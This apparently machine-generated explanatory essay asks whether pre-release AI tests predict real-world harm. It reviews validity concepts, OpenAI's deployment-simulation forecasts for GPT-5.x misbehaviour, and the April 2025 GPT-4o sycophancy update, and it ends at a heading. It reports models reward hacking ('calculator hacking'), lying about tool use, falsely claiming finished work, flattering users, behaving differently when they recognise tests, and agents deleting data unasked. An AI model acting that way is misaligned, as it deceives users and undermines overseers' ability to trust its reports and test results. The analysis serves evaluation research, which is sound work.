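# Does testing AI models before release predict the harm they do afterwards?

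## What it means for a test to predict harm

AI developers and government institutes run pre-deployment tests on a model to help decide whether to release it and on what terms. The models tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model.

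Once a developer has test scores for a nearly finished model, it can release the model as it stands, add protections, limit access to certain customers, or hold the model back. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Zeng and Zhu, 2025) reports that three leading developers added protections to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, although the tests had not shown that they would.

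The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries, says that companies and governments base release decisions partly on pre-release tests. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a standard way of scoring) among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have heavier duties. Both practices assume that a model's scores before release help predict what happens afterwards.

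### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, for instance whether it can find a flaw in software or fix a failed laboratory procedure. The result implies a forecast that nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did. That forecast is only as good as the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that the testers used to bring out the ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on the specific prompt and test items, which makes it hard to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous.

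Propensity tests measure how often a model misbehaves when nobody tells it to, for example by flattering a user, misreporting its own work or taking an action that nobody authorised. The result is used to forecast how often the model will do the same after release. If it misreports its work in 1% of test tasks, the developer would like to conclude that it will do so in about 1% of real ones. That conclusion holds only if the test tasks resemble real tasks and the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

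Safeguard tests examine the protections around a capable model: training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs) and account monitoring. In red-teaming, testers attack these protections and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A good result suggests that later attackers will also fail, or at least need a lot of time. This is quite a demanding forecast, since it uses the results of a small team with a deadline to predict those of everyone who will ever try. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. The outcome can change with who is on the team, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model has.

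### From behaviour to harm

Harm from a model usually comes at the end of a chain of events. In a scam, for example, the model writes a convincing message from a fake bank (model behaviour), a criminal sends it to ten thousand people (misuse), and someone loses their savings (harm). The chain breaks if the criminal never asks for the message, a spam filter catches it, or the recipient rings the bank. The criminal might also have written an equally good message without the model, in which case the harm is real but the model added little to it.

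A model can cause harm without anyone misusing it. A chatbot can give a sick person bad advice, or an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer with little supervision) can delete files that its user needed.

None of these tests measures harm itself, such as injury or financial loss. Capability tests show what a model can do, but not whether anyone will ask it to. Propensity tests measure how the model tends to behave, but not the consequences. Safeguard tests come a little closer to measuring misuse because they include an attacker, but the attacker is invited and the test ends when the model gives the forbidden answer. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they already had. They involve real users, but they end when the task does.

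Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that researchers can check from a model's output alone whether a statement is false. Finding out whether people believe it requires a study with people, and finding out how it spreads requires studying the wider system in which people pass it on. A review cited in the paper found that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. Those shares may well have risen since.

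Harm also depends on exposure, meaning how much people use a model and who those people are. A model that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations will do so 10 times in a million conversations and 10,000 times in a billion, but its test score will be the same in both cases. A forecast of harm therefore needs both a test score and an estimate of use, which must come from outside the test.

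### Predictive validity and its neighbours

The vocabulary for judging tests comes largely from psychology and education. One of its terms, predictive validity, means how well a test result forecasts a later outcome that the test did not measure. For example, a university entrance exam has high predictive validity if students with higher marks tend to do better in their courses.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to AI, drawing on Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and the American Educational Research Association's 2014 testing standards. It classes predictive validity as part of criterion validity, which is agreement between a test and an outside standard. It also argues that validity depends on the claim someone bases on a score, so the same score can support a modest claim but not an ambitious one.

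One of their examples is a test that counts a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions. It can go wrong in at least three separate ways:

- **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the property it is said to measure. A model that refuses nearly every medical question will give few harmful answers and score very well. The score then reflects reticence more than sound medical judgment.
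- **External validity** is whether the result holds in other settings, such as long conversations, other languages, or questions from a frightened person who leaves out the main symptom.
- **Predictive validity** is whether the models that do better on the test go on to give less harmful advice after release, or, further along the chain, whether fewer of their users come to harm.

A test can predict harm correctly even if it measures a model's ability poorly. If a model is reluctant to give medical advice, its score may be a misleading measure of its medical judgment but still correctly predict that its advice will harm few people. Conversely, a test with excellent questions can predict harm poorly if users ignore or misread good answers.

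Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers based on the same framework, reduces the matter to whether what someone tested matches what they claim. A system card might report that a model refused 99% of a set of harmful prompts, which is a different and much narrower claim than that the model is safe to release.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out three conditions a test must meet for its results to predict how a model will behave after release. The test needs enough data to tell a real difference from noise, its inputs have to represent those the model will meet in use, and the model's success has to extend beyond the test items, so that it reflects a property of the model and not practice at passing. The first condition can require many prompts. Even if a model passes all 100 prompts in a random sample, its true failure rate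 could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

### Measuring how well a test predicts

Four measures come up repeatedly in comparisons of tests with outcomes. The numbers below are invented, to show how each one works.

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose five models fail 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of the prompts in a test, and in the year after release investigators count 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 cases of misuse per million users, respectively. The correlation is 0.8. With only five models, chance could easily produce a correlation that high, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.99.

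**Sensitivity** is the share of bad outcomes that the test predicted. Suppose developers release 100 models and 10 of them are later seriously misused. If the test had flagged 20 models as dangerous, including 8 of those 10, its sensitivity is 80%. Sensitivity is easy to inflate, because a test that flags every model scores 100%.

**Positive predictive value** is the share of warnings that came true. In the same example it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. It depends heavily on how common the bad outcome is. If serious misuse followed for only 10 models in 1,000, a test with the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms (12 for every 90 harmless models) would flag about 140 models, only 8 of them correctly, and its positive predictive value would fall to about 6%.

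**Calibration** is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. If a developer gives each of 50 models a 20% chance of serious misuse, about 10 of them should be seriously misused. If 25 are, the forecasts were too low.

Correlation and calibration are easy to confuse, but a test can do well on one and badly on the other. In the correlation example, multiplying every count of misuse by ten would leave the correlation unchanged at 0.8. The table gives another example, using two models.

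| | People harmed per million users, forecast from the test | People harmed per million users, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 20 |
| Model B | 6 | 60 |

The test correctly predicts that B is three times as harmful as A, but it understates the harm from both by a factor of ten. A developer could use it to choose the less harmful model. However, a developer who releases any model predicted to harm fewer than 10 people per million users would release both, and both would exceed that limit. With 100 million users, model A would harm 2,000 people rather than the predicted 200.

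Whether a test predicts harm therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Ranking is enough to pick the safer of two versions. Deciding whether a model meets a release threshold requires an estimate of the rate of harm, or at least a reliable indication of whether that rate is above or below the threshold.

### The "evaluation gap"

Bengio and colleagues say that a model's results in testing before release are an unreliable guide to how useful or risky it will be in practice. They call this an "evaluation gap" and apply it to both capabilities and propensities.

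The gap between test results and real use seems to run in two directions. Tests overstate how useful models are, because models do worse on messy real work than on tidy benchmark tasks. But tests may also miss dangerous abilities, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes. A developer who knows only that there is a gap doesn't know whether to adjust a score up or down.

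Tests before release can fail to predict harm for at least three reasons. First, many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the ability they claim to measure. A model may use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and in some experiments models have performed below their real ability. Second, benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Third, testers cannot think of everything. For example, researchers got past one kind of safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

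The claim about behaviour in use is the most relevant to predictive validity, but the two studies that Bengio and colleagues describe to support it are weaker evidence than they first appear.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to write in a warmer style and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates on questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and the gap was larger when the user stated a false belief. (The Safety Report gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which comes from the paper's abstract, but the averages for the four tasks run from 4.9 to 8.6.) The warm models did about as well as the originals on two common benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful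 requests at similar rates.

The experiment included no deployment, so it doesn't support Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms surface only during deployment. The mistakes surfaced in other tests, some of them standard benchmarks, and a developer could have run those tests before release. The study does show that a model can score well on one test and still have a problem that another test finds. That is useful for choosing tests, but it is little evidence of how well the right test would predict what happens in real use.

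The other study is medical. The Safety Report describes it as finding unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, Bhimani (2025), writing for Hippocratic AI, reports that 6,234 licensed clinicians evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's healthcare agent. He presents this as safety validation inspired by red-teaming and does not state that the callers were patients. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 99.38% in the latest. Even the "potential minor harm" category is a judgment about the advice, not a record of injury to a patient. The study appears to be a very large test run by the company that makes the agent, and it does not compare earlier scores with later outcomes.

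The evaluation gap may still be real, and there is decent indirect evidence for the Safety Report's general suspicion of benchmarks. But the report, which describes itself as a synthesis of existing research, does not measure predictive validity. A developer therefore cannot learn from it how large the gap is for a particular test, or whether some tests have no gap.

To find out whether a test predicts harm, someone has to record the result before release and then check what happened afterwards. Medicine does this routinely. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of heart inflammation, which led to a warning and changed dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17. They want AI developers to compare tests with later monitoring in the same way, and to correct the tests accordingly. If monitoring showed that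 a model's code worked but that users kept misunderstanding it, developers could start testing whether the code is readable. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Carroll (2026) also considers most existing evaluations a poor guide to how often models will misbehave, and checks an alternative against what models did in production traffic, the real conversations they handle after release.

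## OpenAI's forecasts of ChatGPT misbehaviour, checked after release

Carroll and ten colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then measured how often they did after release. This is probably the most direct test of predictive validity that a developer has published. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations from a model already in use and has the unreleased model write the next reply.

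OpenAI tests new models on a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The set helps check whether a new model has improved on a known weakness. But it gives little idea of how often an ordinary user will run into a failure, because it leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave.

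1. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, under conditions as close to the live product as the researchers can manage.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions for each kind, and count the cases. If the grader flags 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000.
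5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to a sample of real GPT-5.4 conversations.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades only the last reply in each conversation. The simulation stops after that reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or how the conversation would have continued. That could matter for problems that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, although the team found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments.

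### The design of the study

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the forecasts are for the three later models. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team ran the simulation long after release. GPT-5.4 is the stricter test because the team fixed those forecasts before looking at what the model had done.

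The forecasts cover 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate, sexual content and replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

For GPT-5.4 the team preregistered three hypotheses, which means that they put them on record, with the scoring rules, before seeing the results:

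- Simulation would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue unchanged.
- Simulation would be more accurate than forecasts based on the difficult prompts.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended) would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The second comparison required a conversion, because failing 10% of the difficult prompts doesn't translate directly into a rate in ordinary use. For each category, the team fitted a line relating the three earlier models' scores on the prompts to their rates in ordinary use, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. A line fitted to three points is a fairly weak way to forecast, so this comparison was not very demanding.

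The team measure each miss by its **symmetric multiplicative error**, the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. A forecast of 1 against a real rate of 2 has the same error as a forecast of 100 against 200, although the second miss involves a hundred times as many unexpected cases.

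### What the forecasts got right

Most of the forecasts were reasonably close. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5×.

Simulation was also good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories that the difficult prompts cover, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7.

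Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test could not detect that the real rate rose, fell and rose again. In the other 10 cases, simulation was right 9 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The difficult prompts did slightly better on the 14 smaller changes, getting 9 right to simulation's 8.

The figure of 12 out of 13 covers changes that turned out to be large, which nobody can know before release. At that point, a developer has to decide whether to believe a simulation that predicts a large change. The rates in the paper by Carroll show 12 predicted changes of at least 1.5×. Ten of these predictions had the right direction, and in 7 of those 10 the real change was also at least 1.5×. This gives a positive predictive value of about 58% (7 of 12) and a sensitivity of about 54% (7 of the 13 large changes), although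 rounding in the published rates could shift a case or two.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91, calculated on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 100. It is easy to get a high correlation here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that puts invented facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's old rates.

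### What the forecasts got wrong

The first hypothesis failed. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of carrying GPT-5.2's rates forward. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about 66% of the time.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

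| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
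| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The preregistered score measures how improbable the real counts would be if the forecast were true, so errors on common behaviours tend to worsen it most. The simulation forecast's score improved a lot because it predicted the jump in lying about tools, and worsened by about as much because it predicted that fabricated facts would halve. Its next largest loss was on calculator hacking.

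Carroll and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. Simulation was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This split is less informative than it looks, because a forecast of no change is off by exactly as much as the rate changes, so the first group contains only its bad forecasts and the second only its good ones.

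OpenAI's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had done a search. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common.

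The automated audit did better with calculator hacking than the forecast did. When the team ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it flagged the behaviour, so OpenAI could probably have found it before users did. But this is only one success, on a fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about. The third hypothesis also held, since an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. This conclusion assumes the audit catches every new kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

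### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these two causes, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had already had with it. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real rates of misbehaviour came from the simulated conditions. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing it with this replay shows the effect of using the older model's conversations.

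Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. The team estimate that with perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main cause of the simulation errors was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, because a developer can measure this kind of error before release by replaying the current model's conversations. The effect of new requests is harder to measure in advance. It may have been small here because the GPT-5 models are fairly similar, and the team warn that their results do not show that the method would work for a model with quite new abilities. After release, real rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when the next model arrived, although OpenAI was also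 updating the models' standing instructions during that time.

Testing a model under realistic conditions is much harder when it uses tools. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to forecast. The team therefore had another model simulate the result of each command. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

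At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a real and simulated pair chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the team gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, records of past commands and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic, but it is weaker evidence that they produce the right rates of misbehaviour. A replay of GPT-5.4's own sessions did come fairly close to its real rates.

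### When the team made the GPT-5.4 forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. They therefore made the new forecasts without knowing the results, but OpenAI could not have used those forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

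After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the figures for the competing forecasts. One was a copying mistake that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The other weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts. The table gives the p-values at each stage, and lower values are stronger evidence for simulation.

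| | Against assuming no change | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative. The final p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Carroll and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three versions, including a correction that hurt their own method's results. The Decoder's news article on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, reports the 92% success rate on large changes (12 of 13) but omits the failed first hypothesis and the miss on calculator hacking.

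### Evaluation awareness

Models may also find deployment simulation harder to recognise as a test than standard tests. This is an advantage because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model look safer than it is.

The team measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. Second, they had a monitoring model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone is grading or overseeing the model.

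| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The standard tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into cheating or deception. The detector seems to have recognised them mostly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests came from people casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

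These figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it did so while taking the test. The chain-of-thought measures are closer to what the model was doing at the time, but they miss any recognition it didn't write down.

It is also harder to show that awareness changes behaviour. A monitoring model rated how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged about 50 in tests of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), 73 in tests of reward hacking, and less than 0.1 in real conversations. This suggests that awareness could distort some test results, although the ratings depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

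Simulated conversations resemble real ones partly because the simulation uses real user messages and, in this experiment, GPT-5.2 was replying in its own past conversations. Tools can still cause small differences. A reply below the forum post by Carroll and colleagues says that tool errors and other surprises can prompt a model to mention a test, in real use as well as in simulation.

A test can be inaccurate even when the model can't recognise it as a test. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, even though the conversations looked real.

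### Repeating the forecasts with public data

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, WildChat's creators offered free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their chats.

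The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private traffic. The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main paper, which covers three of the five models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

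These forecasts are useful for an outside auditor who wants to know roughly which problems are common, but they are not precise enough to check whether a model meets a strict limit. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for six categories related to agents and tools, including calculator hacking and false claims about finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. That seems inconsistent with their average of 3.6×, because these six make up most of the eight categories in that average. This may be because the larger figure uses unadjusted ratios, which become enormous when a count is close to zero. A separate statistical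 test in the post also found significantly worse forecasts for these six, so the weakness is probably real, though its size is unclear. It is also unsurprising, because most WildChat conversations are short exchanges from before people commonly used chatbots as agents.

The researchers then used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, a tool from the AI developer Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The correlation was 0.97 for the 11 models in both rankings. But neither ranking measures how the models behaved after release, and both may only reflect which models are generally better at following instructions and admitting uncertainty. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's other models, although using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the order.

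### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published simulated forecasts for several models, but does not appear to have published a second full check against real ChatGPT traffic. There seems to be no independent replication either.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and described the method as experimental. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates.

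In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, although it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Much of the drop in the harassment forecast probably comes from changes in the measurement.

The July card includes some useful forecasts to check later. OpenAI predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation, which is worth checking after the miss on GPT-5.4. Some predicted changes may be noise, because OpenAI used a significance threshold at which about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed, and did not adjust it for the number of categories.

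OpenAI also reported a partial check on its own coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI monitored employees' real sessions and found an increase of similar size. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included a forecast that employees' sessions with the new model would produce about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol. For disallowed content in ChatGPT, however, the card gives results only from difficult prompts and similar tests.

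OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's new default models in August, also has no simulated forecasts for disallowed content. It does include a small example of a standard test and live use giving different results. In difficult conversations with simulated users, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI tried the model in live traffic, it saw no increase in bad replies, and it said it would investigate the difference.

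### What the forecasts measured

The study forecasts how often one model will flag another model's replies. The team used the same grader for the forecasts and the real rates, so its mistakes can cancel out. If it missed half of all hateful replies in both samples, the forecast for hate would still look accurate. OpenAI had validated the graders for its system cards, but the comparison cannot reveal errors that occur equally in both samples.

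The results also apply mainly to ordinary chat. For the main study, Carroll and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Codex, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and people who intend to misuse a model may well be under-represented in that group. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, which could include some of the most dangerous failures.

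Like other propensity tests, the study did not measure harm to users. For emotional reliance, where the real rate was three times the forecast, the team counted replies that encouraged dependence on the chatbot but did not check whether anyone became dependent.

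## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI was withdrawing the update by 28 April.

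### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. It also made changes involving the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that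 removes the changes one at a time.

### The checks before release

The update went through four kinds of check. The last was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
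| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use among a small number of users | Users liked it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI narrowed many versions of the update to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

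OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' doubts alone were reason to hold HH back, and it released the update because users had responded well. Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

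Most of the test results may well have been correct. OpenAI does not say that the update was worse at maths or coding than its scores suggested. OpenAI's mistake was to predict from good results on those subjects, together with users' approval, that the model would behave well in general.

### OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy

None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. That alone could explain why the scores gave no warning.

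The harm was foreseeable, however. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was also researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process.

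A sycophancy test would probably have caught the problem, since users noticed it within two days, but a bad score might not have stopped the release. OpenAI already had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It might have treated a sycophancy score the same way, especially since the A/B result was good.

### Approval was a poor stand-in for benefit

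Someone with a bad business idea may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the idea brilliant, then lose their savings a year later. A short A/B test will record only the thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

Another weakness of the A/B test was that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the update and to judge it. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them in a test, whether by being more helpful or more flattering, so the good result was not independent evidence that the training had worked as intended. Higher approval could even have been a sign of sycophancy.

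Users' daily return is also weak evidence that a chatbot is good for them. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

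It is also unclear whether the A/B test correctly predicted approval, because OpenAI's accounts give no ratings from the days after release. Most users may have gone on liking HH while a minority complained, or they may have tired of the flattery. The users who complained were the most vocal and may not have been typical. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of user discussions about ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them, while other users welcomed the validation and some found it therapeutic.

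### The testers' warning

OpenAI describes the testers' warning as vague. Some felt the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too inclined to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts give quite different impressions of how much OpenAI knew, but both could be true if those discussions took place outside the formal testing.

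The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers and letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh expert judgment. His commentary, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, has the same title as OpenAI's post.

The testers were right about this update, but one correct warning does not show how much weight their doubts deserved. That also depends on how often they had doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account does not include the testers' opinions of the others. If they had doubts about all five, following their advice would have blocked every update.

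The missing test seems to be the most important of the three explanations. A bad sycophancy score would have supported the testers' impression and given OpenAI evidence to weigh against the A/B result. But the problem with measuring user approval may be harder to fix. A company can add a test for each harm it thinks of, but any harmful behaviour that users enjoy will keep scoring well on measures of approval.

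### What happened to users

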